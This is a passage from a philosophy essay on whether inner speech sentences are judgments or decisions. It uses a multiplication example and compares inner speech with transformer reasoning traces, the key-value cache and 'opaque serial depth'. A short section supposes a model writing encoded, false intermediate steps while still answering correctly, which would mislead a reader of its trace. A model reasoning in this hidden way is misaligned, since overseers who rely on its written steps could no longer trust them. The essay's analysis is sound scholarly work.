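Carruthers needs a reason to think that people never have direct access to their decisions, and he relies partly on experiments on confabulation. Shepherd argues that most of these experiments show something else. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), participants judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs did not differ in any relevant way, but participants favored the rightmost pair by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position when asked why. They were wrong about the causes of their judgment, but this doesn't mean they were unaware of making it.

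The same can happen with decisions. In Shepherd's example, a father gives his daughter the last ice cream sandwich because he pictures how happy she will be, then tells the family that she deserved it. His explanation is wrong, but he may still know that he decided to give it to her. Carruthers therefore needs cases in which people are wrong about having made a decision at all, and he cites two experiments.

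*Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task* (Brasil-Neto et al., 1992) reports one experiment. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a magnetic pulse from a device held near the head to stimulate the brain underneath. Participants waited for the click of the stimulator and then chose whether to move their left or right index finger. In one condition the experimenters pointed the device away from the participant, and in others they stimulated motor or prefrontal areas.

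Stimulation of the motor areas affected which finger people moved, but only when they moved quickly. According to Shepherd, 80% of movements within 200 milliseconds of the click were on the side opposite the stimulation, since each half of the brain controls the opposite hand. At response times between 200 and 1,100 milliseconds, Brasil-Neto found no effect on which hand people chose. Prefrontal stimulation gave results similar to the control. The participants were unaware of the bias, and the team concluded that outside influence on the preparation of a movement need not disrupt a person's "conscious perception of volition".

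Carruthers interprets these decisions as imaginary. On his reading, the pulse caused the movement, and the participants then reported deciding to make it. He argues that the brain does not make decisions in the motor cortex and that stimulating that area could not plausibly cause one, so the participants had no decision to be aware of.

Shepherd replies that the pulse produced a bias, which is much less than control. Simple arithmetic supports him. If people would otherwise have moved each finger half the time, the pulse needed to change the outcome in only about three out of ten quick trials to produce the rise to 80%. Shepherd also points out that the paper doesn't say how participants described their lack of awareness, so it is unclear whether they reported deciding anything.

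The motor cortex is also less separate from decision-making than Carruthers' reading requires. Shepherd cites a 2012 experiment by Selen and colleagues, in which participants judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right and answered with a joystick. When the experimenters jolted the participants' arms partway through, their reflexes were stronger the more evidence they had already seen. The motor system was apparently preparing the response as the decision developed. So the magnetic pulse may have led people to choose a finger they were already close to choosing. This is only one possible explanation, but it fits the suggestion by Brasil-Neto's team that the response was already near its threshold when the pulse arrived.

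The other experiment, by Wegner and Wheatley (1999), tested whether people can feel they intended something that someone else did. As Shepherd describes it, each participant sat opposite a confederate, who was secretly working with the experimenters. Together they held a wooden square on top of a computer mouse and moved a cursor around a screen showing about 50 objects, such as a swan and a car. They were supposed to stop on an object every 30 seconds or so, and music in their headphones signalled when to get ready. The participant also heard words, supposedly as distractions, that sometimes named an object on the screen.

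On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop, and on others the participant was free to stop it. Participants then rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). They rated unforced stops at about 56. They rated forced stops at about 44 if they had heard the object's name, such as "swan", 30 seconds earlier, but at about 60 if they had heard it 5 seconds earlier. Carruthers thinks the participants' mindreading faculty inferred that they had decided to stop at the swan because they had recently thought of a swan and the cursor stopped there.

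Shepherd objects that all of these ratings are rather low. Nobody knows how participants understood the scale, and a 60 might only have meant that they felt they had played some part in the stop. He expects people who decided on a stop and made it alone to give ratings close to 100. In their commentary on Carruthers' 2009 article, Fiala and Nichols similarly noted that people usually confabulate with low confidence, often after first saying "I don't know", and took this as some evidence that ordinary introspection works by a different mechanism.

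The cursor experiment partly supports Carruthers. Hearing a word at the right moment raised people's ratings by about 16 points for stops they hadn't made, so they were probably inferring their intentions at least in part. But they had good reason to be confused, because they were sharing a mouse with a stranger, and they rated some forced stops higher than stops they had been free to make. The letter writer doesn't have that reason for confusion, since no one else is controlling the pen.

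Neither experiment tests mediation directly. The participants weren't asked to say a decision to themselves, and nobody measured what happened between saying it and acting. At most, the results show that people sometimes infer what they have decided. Peters argues in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes* that, on either of the two most common approaches to consciousness, decisions could still be conscious even if people always knew them by unconscious interpretation. Shepherd claims only that Carruthers has not proved his case, and grants that people may never consciously decide anything.

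### Which further steps matter

Carruthers's rule disqualifies an event as a decision only if further practical reasoning follows it. As with judgments, he can't let every later process disqualify an event, or nothing in a brain would be a decision. Someone reaching for a mug of coffee makes many small adjustments to their hand on the way, using visual information they aren't conscious of, but these adjustments don't show that the person was still undecided about picking it up.

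Even this rule is too strict. A person who has decided to write to their representative still has to work out whether to send a letter or an email, what to put first, and whether it can wait until later, which is all practical reasoning. If a decision had to be the last deliberative event before the action, the person wouldn't have decided to write until just before they started writing. The rule should exclude only further reasoning about whether to write at all.

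The belief "I have decided to write" can be part of such reasoning in a way that adjustments of the hand cannot. It is an interpretation of the sentence, which the speaker could have interpreted differently. It also leads to action only together with a desire that is stronger in some people than in others. If someone says "I shall write to my representative" and could still take this as either a resolution or a daydream, they haven't decided yet. A restricted version of Carruthers' premise survives the objections: a sentence is not a decision if it can lead to an intention only through a further interpretation that could go either way.

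A sentence can still be a decision even if a further mental step follows it. A speaker who has spent ten minutes on the question, and who nearly always does what they tell themselves they will do, may take the sentence as final as automatically as they understand its words. They may also form the belief that they have decided, but the outcome doesn't depend on that belief. A further step, even a belief about oneself, therefore disqualifies the sentence only if it could still leave the question open. How often it does is an empirical question that neither the finger nor the cursor experiment answers.

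Shepherd suggests a different way to defend the claim that we make conscious decisions, even if Carruthers is right about how the mind works. Someone on a couch considers getting up in five seconds, says inwardly "sounds good", and starts counting down. Suppose this raises to 0.9 the probability that their unconscious processes will form the intention to get up. Shepherd thinks the conscious assent would then be in charge, and that it might be reasonable to revise the concept of deciding so that the assent counts as a decision. He would not say this if unconscious processes commonly overrode conscious assent, though he accepts that they sometimes do, as in weakness of will.

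But a high probability isn't enough. A dentist who says "open wide" makes it at least as likely that the patient will open their mouth, and the dentist's words are not the patient's decision. The reason the person sometimes stays on the couch also matters, and we can't tell it from the figure of 0.9. If they decided to get up and then lost their nerve at "four", they made a decision and failed to carry it out. If they never took "sounds good" as more than a pleasant thought, they hadn't decided anything.

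Even if some inner sentences are decisions, it is harder to show that any are judgments. A decision is supposed to produce an intention, and a speaker who automatically treats "I shall write to my representative" as binding ends up with one. A judgment has to produce a belief, and if Carruthers is right about the juror, treating a sentence as binding often doesn't produce one.

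## A multiplication done in inner speech: the view that the words are the judgments

Someone with 86 boxes of 47 tiles each wants to know the total. They silently say to themselves "47 times 80 is 3,760", then "47 times 6 is 282", then "together, 4,042", and write 4,042 on an order form. Each of these sentences affects what the person does within seconds, whereas an inner sentence about polar bears may have no visible effect for months. Most people also couldn't reach the answer without some steps like these. If any inner sentences are judgments, these ought to be among them.

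"47 times 80 is 3,760" looks like a judgment, because it answers a small question and the person relies on the answer when they add up at the end. But first they have to keep it in mind while they work out 47 times 6, perhaps by repeating "3,760, 3,760". The repetitions answer no further question and work more like a note on a scrap of paper. On the most influential model of working memory, the system that keeps information ready during a task, the sounds of words fade within one or two seconds. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) explain in their review *Inner Speech* that people refresh them by rehearsal, which uses inner speech or something very similar.

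So the same words may be a judgment when the person first says them and a note a moment later. The person hardly needs to store "47 times 6 is 282", because the addition comes next. If they use "six sevens are forty-two" along the way, they are probably just recalling something they learned at school, and with that line they report a standing belief.

The intermediate results are hard to count as judgments under Carruthers' causal-role test, which requires a judgment to produce a standing belief. Few people will remember the next morning what 47 times 80 is. It seems best to say that they believed the result, but only during the calculation. If someone had interrupted to ask whether 47 times 80 was 3,760, they would have said yes and meant it.

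Using a note also takes interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wade Munroe argues that working memory stores only the sound of a number word, so the person has to interpret the sound as a number again before adding it. He concludes that inner speech is essential to this kind of reasoning and not just an aid. Interpreting the sound is a further step between "47 times 80 is 3,760" and the addition. But understanding a familiar number word doesn't require reconsidering what 47 times 80 is, so this step is no more damaging to the view that the words are the judgments than the storage and retrieval that any judgment needs in order to have later effects.

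### A threshold of certainty

Munroe (2023) argues in *Thinking through talking to yourself* that inner utterances can themselves be judgments or suppositions, depending on the role they play in working memory. An utterance functions as a judgment when the person feels certainty about it above their threshold for accepting a claim. They then stop inquiring and may act on the utterance, for instance by saying it aloud.

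The certainty comes from metacognitive monitoring, the processes that track how well the person's own thinking is going. Munroe connects this certainty with what psychologists call the feeling of rightness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that this feeling is a cue to the monitoring system that a mental state can appropriately play the role of a judgment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person with the tiles accepts a result when their certainty is above 0.8. "47 times 6 is 282" comes to them with a certainty of 0.6. That makes it a guess, so they check it by taking three sixes away from 50 times 6, which is 300, and get 282. They say "47 times 6 is 282" again, now with a certainty of 0.95, and add it to 3,760. Both utterances have the same words and meaning, but on Munroe's account only the second is a judgment and serves as a premise in the sum.

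The threshold can matter as much as the certainty. Munroe thinks that monitoring assigns roles flexibly, according to context. If the person only wanted a rough idea of whether the tiles would cover a floor, they might accept a result with a certainty of 0.5, and their original "47 times 6 is 282" would already have been a judgment. A result doesn't have to be correct to be a judgment. Someone who says "47 times 6 is 272" with complete confidence has judged that it is, and will order 4,032 tiles as a result.

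This account handles suppositions well. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number feels no certainty about it, and so doesn't judge that there is one. The account does less well with sentences that feel certain but don't settle any question. Someone who repeats "3,760" to remember it may be as certain of it as before, and so may someone who recites the seven times table to fall asleep. If a judgment has to conclude some reasoning, certainty isn't enough, because the utterance must also answer a question that the person hadn't yet settled.

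### Whether the monitoring is a further step

Carruthers could reply that the monitoring is the mediation he means. On his testimony route, a person checks an inner sentence before accepting it. If the person relies on "47 times 6 is 282" only after the monitoring system has assessed it, the assessment settled the question and the sentence was an input.

Munroe's answer depends on when the certainty arrives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a single mental state represents the sound of the utterance, its meaning and how likely it is to be true. The person then experiences the certainty as part of the sentence, rather than judging the sentence once it is complete. Carruthers accepts something similar about seeing, since the zoo visitor sees the animal as a bear from the start. He also thinks the mind binds the sound and meaning of an inner sentence together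 before broadcasting it, so he would need to explain why it can't bind in a degree of certainty too. Some global workspace theorists argue that it must, because the processes that combine the workspace's contents have to give more weight to the reliable ones.

Unlike the consistency and commitment routes, this kind of monitoring also doesn't require people to think about their own minds. A child can feel sure that six sevens are forty-two without thinking "this is something I believe". Munroe can therefore say, much as Frankish does about decisions, that the lower-level processing makes the sentence function as a judgment without itself being the judgment.

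The comparison with the threshold is harder for Munroe to explain. Even if the certainty comes with the words, something has to determine whether it is high enough, and that may depend on what the person wants, such as to avoid paying for surplus tiles. When "47 times 6 is 282" came with a certainty of 0.6, the person checked it, and nobody should call that utterance a judgment. At 0.95 they went straight on to the addition, which suggests that they considered the question settled. But if the monitoring had approved the answer before the words formed, the sentence looks like a report of a judgment already made. Munroe needs the approval to come with the words, neither earlier nor later, and introspection is probably too coarse to show whether it does.

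### Exact numbers without words

Munroe has a separate argument that would rule out the report reading for arithmetic. In *What's So Special About Reasoning?* (2023), he describes working out 15 times 6 in the head as a series of judgments that 6 times 5 is 30, that 6 times 10 is 60, and that together they make 90. He argues that people can make such judgments only in a learned "numeric code", such as English number words. Without one, they can represent exact quantities only up to about three or four, and larger quantities only approximately. The Pirahã and Mundurukú of the Amazon, whose languages have few if any words for exact quantities, cannot reliably do elementary calculations. If Munroe is right, the inner sentence "47 times 6 is 282" could not have reported a thought already formed without a numeric code.

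The code needn't consist of words, since some people, mostly in Asian countries that teach the method, calculate by imagining moving the beads of an abacus. In *Talking to Ourselves*, Munroe also limits the strongest claim to certain abstract concepts, such as whole numbers, and denies that all conceptual thinking is inner speech. People can presumably think about polar bears in other ways, so even if the argument works for 282, it wouldn't show that saying "polar bears are endangered" in inner speech is a judgment.

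Needing number words is also different from needing to hear them inwardly. In the same essay, Munroe defines inner speech broadly, as whatever the language faculty does when it is neither producing nor responding to speech aloud. Some of that could happen without any inner voice. Carruthers could agree that nobody can judge that 47 times 6 is 282 without number words, but say that the judgment is an unconscious event in which the language faculty puts those words together, and that the person hears the sentence only afterwards.

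Munroe himself raises a further problem in *Semiotics in the head* (2023). People make slips in inner speech as they do aloud. Someone might silently say "47 times 80 is 3,670" when they meant 3,760. If the thought is in the words, it is hard to say what the slip departs from. It might depart from the method of calculation the person was following, which wouldn't require an earlier thought that the words got wrong. But if they then correctly add 282 to 3,760, they apparently already had the right number in some other form. Munroe offers an account of what makes an inner utterance a slip, and his view needs that account to cover this case.

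### Thinking as speaking

Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, goes further than Munroe and argues that a thought of this kind doesn't exist before the person says it. He extends his argument about decisions, that content and force come together only in the words. Force is what makes an utterance an assertion, for example, rather than a question or an order. Frankfort argues that when we say what someone thought, we mean the force as well as the content, so the thought wasn't complete until they spoke. He regards a thought as an action, and he calls what exists in the head beforehand "information" and not yet a thought.

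A person might say "4,042" as a guess or as a conclusion. Munroe holds that the difference is how certain the person feels, while Frankfort holds that guessing and concluding are different acts with the same content. The two views could have different implications for a pupil who runs out of time in an exam, says "4,042, then" and writes it down without much confidence. The pupil has concluded that the answer is 4,042, but on Munroe's account, whether this is a judgment depends on how far the pupil's threshold has dropped.

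Frankfort also holds that the person performs the calculation by speaking inwardly, much as someone might turn on a light by flipping a switch. They don't need a separate intention to say "282", because saying it is intentional as part of the larger task. In *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language*, Munroe doubts that people control inner speech in the way that speech acts are usually thought to require. He points out that we use inner speech to plan and correct what we say aloud, but have no further inner voice for planning and correcting inner speech. He suggests that the usual theories of speech acts may be at fault. Frankfort could reply that control over the whole sum is enough. The person can start it, stop it or go back over a line, and the calculation would be useless if they could also choose the answer.

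One clear attraction of the speech-act view is that it allows inner speech to be true or false. Gregory points out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech* that if inner speech were only imagined sound, it could represent a sound more or less accurately but couldn't be true or false. Yet "47 times 6 is 282" seems to be true even when nobody says it aloud, and a judgment has to be the kind of thing that can be true.

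But Frankfort's argument is about when the speech act is complete, and the thinker may have settled the question before then. Someone might picture the digits 282, be satisfied with them, and only then say "282". Their thought, in Frankfort's sense, begins with the words, but they had already made up their mind. Carruthers could therefore accept the whole argument about content and force and still say that the inner assertion isn't the judgment.

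Martínez-Manrique and Vicente (2015), in *The activity view of inner speech*, also treat inner speech as something people do, but they deny that it has one proper function in cognition and think it inherits the many uses of speaking aloud. They oppose what they call the format view, which holds that people use inner speech because a language-like format makes conscious thinking possible. Someone doing the multiplication might say "3,760" to hold on to it, "now the sixes" to direct their attention, "come on" to keep going, and "4,042" to state the result. If these are just different uses of speech, there is no more reason to expect every inner sentence to be a judgment than to expect everything people say aloud to be an assertion.

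They also point to the beeper studies, in which thoughts without words or images took up about 22% of conscious experience on average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they suggest that such a thought occurs when a person starts to produce an inner sentence but stops once the message has formed. If a person can think "now add them" this way in the middle of the sum, they can take that step without the sounds of the words. This would make it less likely that the sound of a sentence settles anything, though the message behind it still might.

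### Blocked, absent and lost inner speech

Psychologists test what inner speech is for by occupying it with something else. In articulatory suppression, participants repeat irrelevant words, such as the days of the week, while doing another task. Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam (2001), in *Working memory and the control of action*, used this method in seven experiments. Participants worked through lists of sums that either used one operation throughout or alternated between addition and subtraction. The alternating lists took longer, and suppression mainly impaired performance on those. Demanding executive tasks impaired performance on both kinds of list. So people seem to have needed inner speech more for keeping track of which operation came next than for adding and subtracting.

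*Effect of articulatory suppression on task-switching performance* (2004) reports a later series of experiments that supports this interpretation. Suppression made switching between tasks harder when participants had no cue telling them which task came next, but made no difference when they had one. Tapping didn't have the same effect, so the difficulty didn't come just from doing two things at once.

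Longer sums depend on inner speech in another way. In *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, suppression always made people worse at mental arithmetic, but it did less harm when they could rearrange the problem by hand than when they had to keep their palms on the table. The researchers suggest that suppression made it harder to rehearse interim totals, and that moving things around partly made up for this. The "3,760" in the tile sum is an interim total of this kind.

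The most striking result of this kind that Munroe cites is that adults who knew number words, while repeating meaningful speech as they heard it (verbal shadowing), did no better than the Pirahã had done on the same number tasks. Verbal interference has little effect on people who use a mental abacus, but tapping a rhythm on a keyboard disrupts their calculations, presumably because they imagine moving the beads with their hands.

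People who report little inner speech provide a different test. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. The low group did worse on a test of verbal working memory and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed, but the groups did not differ in how well they switched between tasks. People with little inner speech may keep their place in other ways. The study doesn't show whether anyone manages with no inner speech at all. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepts the group differences but thinks they give no grounds for concluding that some people have no inner speech.

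Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, has more dramatic effects. According to Munroe, studies consistently find that people with more severe aphasia have more trouble with mathematics, and that those with global aphasia, who may understand or produce only a handful of expressions, have the most. But a large stroke can damage both the areas that serve language and neighboring areas that serve calculation, which weakens this evidence. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley and colleagues, 2005) also describes exceptions, three men with severely impaired grammar who could still calculate, even when the problems contained brackets. Munroe could reply that written digits are a numeric code too, but they aren't inner sentences.

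Munroe also describes an expert in the mental abacus who could no longer picture the beads after a stroke in the right half of her brain, but could still calculate with Japanese number words. As she recovered, her brain activity during calculation shifted from language areas back toward visual and spatial ones. She could apparently reach the same kinds of conclusion with or without words.

### Why a necessary sentence may not be a judgment

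None of these results shows that the words are judgments, because a task can depend on words for other reasons. In the switching experiments, a cue from the experimenter, which isn't a judgment, served the same purpose as inner speech. Many people need a pencil to multiply 47 by 86, but nobody thinks the marks on the paper are their judgments, even though the marks represent the right numbers and erasing them would ruin the calculation.

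In *What's So Special About Reasoning?*, Munroe compares Tetsuo, who multiplies 15 by 6 on an imagined abacus, with Kaori, who uses a real one. They use the same kinds of expression and follow the same rules. Munroe argues that Kaori's beads are part of how she arrives at her belief, but he doesn't count them as mental states, because they are outside her mind. So a representation can be an essential part of a calculation without being a judgment. Being inside the head doesn't obviously make it one, and Tetsuo's imagined beads might be related to his judgments just as Kaori's wooden beads are to hers. On Munroe's account, whether an inner utterance is a judgment depends on the certainty with which the person experiences it, which experiments on speed and errors don't measure.

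In a more direct test, a screen could show "3,760 + 282" while the person with the tiles recites the days of the week, so that they wouldn't need words to remember the numbers or the next step. If they then finished the sum normally, they had mainly been using inner speech to hold notes and keep their place. If they still took unusually long to settle on 4,042, saying the answer might be part of settling it. Even then, Carruthers could say that the inner sentence normally causes the judgment, since blocking a cause delays its effect. When a language model writes out the same sum, an experimenter can also change a line and see what follows, which nobody can yet do with a sentence in someone's head.

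## The same multiplication in a reasoning trace: how a model reads its own tokens back

Suppose the person with the tiles asks a language model for the total instead. Before answering, the model writes "47 × 80 = 3,760. 47 × 6 = 282. Total: 4,042". A person might say nearly the same lines silently. As before, "3,760" has to stay available while the second product is worked out. Nobody can yet trace how a silent "3,760" reaches the addition in someone's head. But if a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can record every number the model computes along the way, even if they don't know what those numbers represent.

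### How the model writes "3,760"

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard design. The software first splits the text into tokens. Many models would split "3,760" into pieces such as "3", "," and "760", but each piece goes through the same process, so for simplicity this section treats the number as one token.

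The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. In this step, called embedding, it looks up one vector for the token and adds another for the token's position. The "47" in the first product and the "47" in the second therefore start out with slightly different vectors.

Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward step then works on each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector.

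For the attention step, the model multiplies each position's vector by three matrices that it learned in training. This gives a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this position, the key encodes what kind of information a position has, and the value is the information itself. To find how relevant position j is to position i, the model compares i's query with j's key:

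score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and d is the length of the key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share(i, j) = e^score(i, j) / (the sum of e^score(i, m) over every position m up to i)

The model weights each value by its share and adds the results. It can use only the current and earlier positions, because later ones don't exist yet when it is generating text.

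Suppose the model has written everything up to "Total:" and needs the two products. In this invented example, the scores at this position are 4 for "3,760", 2 for "282" and 0 for "80". If these were the only tokens, their shares would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the attention step would bring in mostly the value for "3,760". Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with different matrices. Another head might give most of its share to "282", and the feed-forward step could then combine the two. Real models usually spread this work over many heads, and it is much harder to follow.

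After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary. At the equals sign after "47 × 80", it might give "3,760" a probability of 0.97 and "3,670" a probability of 0.01. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, chance comes in only when the software picks a token, often after ruling out the unlikely ones. If it draws "3,760", it adds that token to the text.

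At that moment "3,760" has no keys or values. The model computed the product at the equals sign, but it embeds "3,760" and runs it through the layers only on the next step. That step produces the probabilities for the next token, perhaps a period. It also produces a key and a value for "3,760" in every layer, which the model attends to when it later processes "Total:".

### What passes from one position to later ones

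The software stores the keys and values from every layer in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. When the model processes "Total:", it can therefore use what it computed at the equals sign as well as the number it wrote there.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that later positions can use a layer's result only in higher layers. If the product first appears in layer 40 of a 60-layer model, at the equals sign, then layers 41 to 60 can read it from the cache at later positions, but layers 1 to 40 can't. If it first appeared in layer 60, no layer at later positions could read it, because there is no layer 61 and the cache doesn't include the last layer's output.

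The last layer's result therefore affects later positions only through the text token that the software draws. Once "3,760" is in the text, it enters at the first layer, and every layer at every later position can use it. But a token can't carry much information compared with the vector it came from, which may have thousands of entries. Wang and colleagues put the limit at the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

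The sampled token doesn't show how close the alternatives were. "3,760" looks the same in the text whether its probability was 0.97 or 0.48. According to *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), the final state keeps more information about the range of possible next tokens than the sampled token does. The lower layers may have encoded some of the uncertainty at the equals sign, where higher layers can still access it.

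### The whiteboard and the cache

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, seem to contradict this. They argue that only the text carries information from one step of generation to the next. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to its state on entering the room. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. The person might do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that an outsider would misread.

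In their notation, S₀ is the user's question, M is the model, and each step adds one token to the text so far:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Here ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. M receives only S(k). They argue that the cache doesn't change this, because the model could recompute everything in it from the text.

Both accounts are correct. Given the model's weights, the text fixes every key and value in the cache, so deleting and rebuilding the cache would not change the output. But the rebuilt cache would again contain the layer-40 result at the equals sign, and layers 41 to 60 would again read it at "Total:". Levy and colleagues describe what the software has to keep between steps, whereas Wang and colleagues describe which results affect which others within the computation. Similarly, the subtotals on a tax form could be recalculated from the entries above, but the later lines still use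 them.

The whiteboard analogy is slightly misleading here. To match a transformer, the person would have to reread the board each time, have exactly the same thoughts at each word as before, and use those thoughts as well as the words. So even though the text is the only lasting record, the model might get the product from the written "3,760", from the result it computed internally at the equals sign, or partly from both. Experimenters can test this by changing the written number.

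The cache from before the draw lacks one piece of information, the token that the software picked. Levy and colleagues therefore treat the random seed, the number that determines the draws, as part of the model's input.

They use the Catalan numbers to show how little a written record may reveal. These begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each depends on all the earlier ones. To get 42, one pairs the first five numbers with the same five in reverse order and adds the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A simple program could read the list, work out the next number and add it. It couldn't continue without the list, but the list doesn't show the multiplications. A different program might work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second, so its list would be 1, 5, 42.

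Another program could add 10 to everything it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still answer 42. If a model did this with the tiles, it would write "47 × 80 = 3,770", which is false, and still reach the right total. Someone reading the trace would credit the model with a judgment it hadn't made.

This is possible, but unlikely for a simple sum. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human text may incline models to use words with their usual meanings. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make a similar argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. But they warn that training a model to solve problems gives it a separate incentive, and that much more of this training could weaken the connection between words and their usual meanings.

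### What the written steps add

A transformer can do many computations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence before it produces a token. Suppose someone shuffles five cups hundreds of times and asks where the ball is. Each shuffle starts from the result of the last, and a model that answers immediately has only one pass through its layers to follow them all. If it writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, it can start from that arrangement and use all its layers again for the next shuffle.

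Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. They also trained transformers on several tasks, including one much like the cups. A few layers were enough when the models wrote out steps, but without those steps the models needed very many layers or failed altogether.

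How much the steps help depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, they help only slightly. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

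These theorems concern what a transformer could do with ideal weights, which training may not find. The proofs also simplify the attention step. The claim that some problems require written steps depends on widely believed but unproven conjectures.

The theorems don't show that the tile sum needs written steps. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), multiplication belongs to a class of problems that shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Researchers think transformers that answer immediately are limited to roughly this class. A model might therefore produce 4,042 without writing anything first. If it does better when it writes the intermediate lines, this is probably because of how it learned to multiply.

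Recent work on "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of basic operations a model can carry out without passing through readable text, points to the same conclusion. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits from 4,490 operations for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different measure and find no open-source model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. On their measure, a long trace has no more opaque depth than a single step, because any longer chain has to go through a written token. But multiplying two-digit numbers takes far fewer than 4,000 sequential operations.

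In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) argues that the success of language models shows how useful natural language is as a medium of thought, because language leaves out most of the detail that makes general reasoning intractable. For example, *War and Peace* takes up about as much storage as half a minute of low-quality video. He thinks reasoning models support his conclusion. If he is right, it is no accident that models reason in sentences, but sentences used for thinking can express suppositions and reminders as well as judgments.

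Some newer designs pass on more than the text token. Wang and colleagues built models that combine the last layer's result with the token and feed both back into the first layer. In such a model, the written "3,760" would no longer be the only way for the last layer's result to reach later positions. But a model may not make much use of the extra information. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, studied models that fed back internal states in place of written steps. Swapping these states between questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers, while swapping written steps changed 53% to 75%.

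It is less clear how far the standard description fits the most advanced commercial models. Fortune (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design, which runs a token through the same layers more than once. Raschka notes that looping, like adding layers, adds hidden computation before each token. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. If so, the written token probably still has much the same role, unless results from later loops feed into earlier loops at the next position.

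### Whether "3,760" is broadcast, and whether it is sensory

A written token fits Carruthers' idea of a broadcast sentence well in one way. Every layer at every later position can use the written "3,760", whereas an unwritten result is available only to layers above the one that computed it.

At a new position, the lowest layer can access the last layer's conclusions only through the text. Similarly, in Carruthers's theory, the mindreading faculty can access judgments only through sensory events such as inner speech. But the model's higher layers can also read many unwritten results directly, while his theory holds that the mindreading faculty has no direct access to judgments.

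Broadcasting also works differently in a transformer than in global workspace theory, where selection comes before the broadcast. A transformer puts every token in the cache, and each attention head then selects from it separately. A comma is as available as "3,760". If every head gave "3,760" a share of its attention near zero, the number would have almost no effect despite having been "broadcast".

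People and models also differ in what receives the broadcast. In a person, an inner sentence can affect memory, emotion and planning. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, thinks that inner speech helps to coordinate these separate faculties, and he compares a language model to the language faculty alone. He points out that a pure language model has no lasting memories of its own life, no stable desires and no bodily emotions. On his view, "3,760" goes only to other parts of a single faculty, which is enough for adding 282. This limit would matter more for the sentence about polar bears, although developers now connect many models to tools and stored memories, which a written sentence can also affect.

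A text token isn't sensory in the ordinary sense, because it has no sound and the model doesn't need to recognize it the way a listener picks out a word from noise. But Carruthers' argument depends mostly on a weaker claim, that inner speech reaches the rest of the mind by the same channel as other people's speech. A model's own tokens meet this condition more clearly than inner speech does. Apart from its position, "3,760" gets the same embedding whether the user or the model wrote it, though the higher layers may well distinguish the two by their context.

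### What could count as a standing belief

Under the causal-role test, something counts as a judgment only if it produces a standing belief. In people, this presumably means some lasting change in the brain. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so writing "47 × 80 = 3,760" does not change them. If standing beliefs have to be in the weights, no line in a trace can produce one.

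But this standard seems too strict. The person with the tiles believed that 47 × 80 is 3,760 only during the calculation, and the model's text and cache last that long too. While the model works out 47 × 6, its attention heads may put little weight on "3,760", but the number remains available for the addition, much like a belief someone holds without thinking about it. If the user interrupted to ask for 47 × 80, the model would very likely output 3,760.

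But a note on paper would also remain available. A stored result is more like a belief when the system relies on it as true across different tasks. A model would be relying on "3,760" in this way if it used the number in the sum, gave it in reply to a question and objected when the user said 3,670, but not if it merely copied the number into the next line. So the best candidate for the standing belief is the stored text together with the model's disposition to use it, and that belief ends when the software clears the conversation.

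This makes the polar bear sentence, which led to a donation months later, a harder case than the sum. If a model writes the sentence in a trace and the software then deletes the trace, the sentence can't affect anything months later. It could have a lasting effect if the software saved it as a memory and put it back into the text of later conversations, where the model would read it again as it would any other text.

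### Whether reading a token back is mediation

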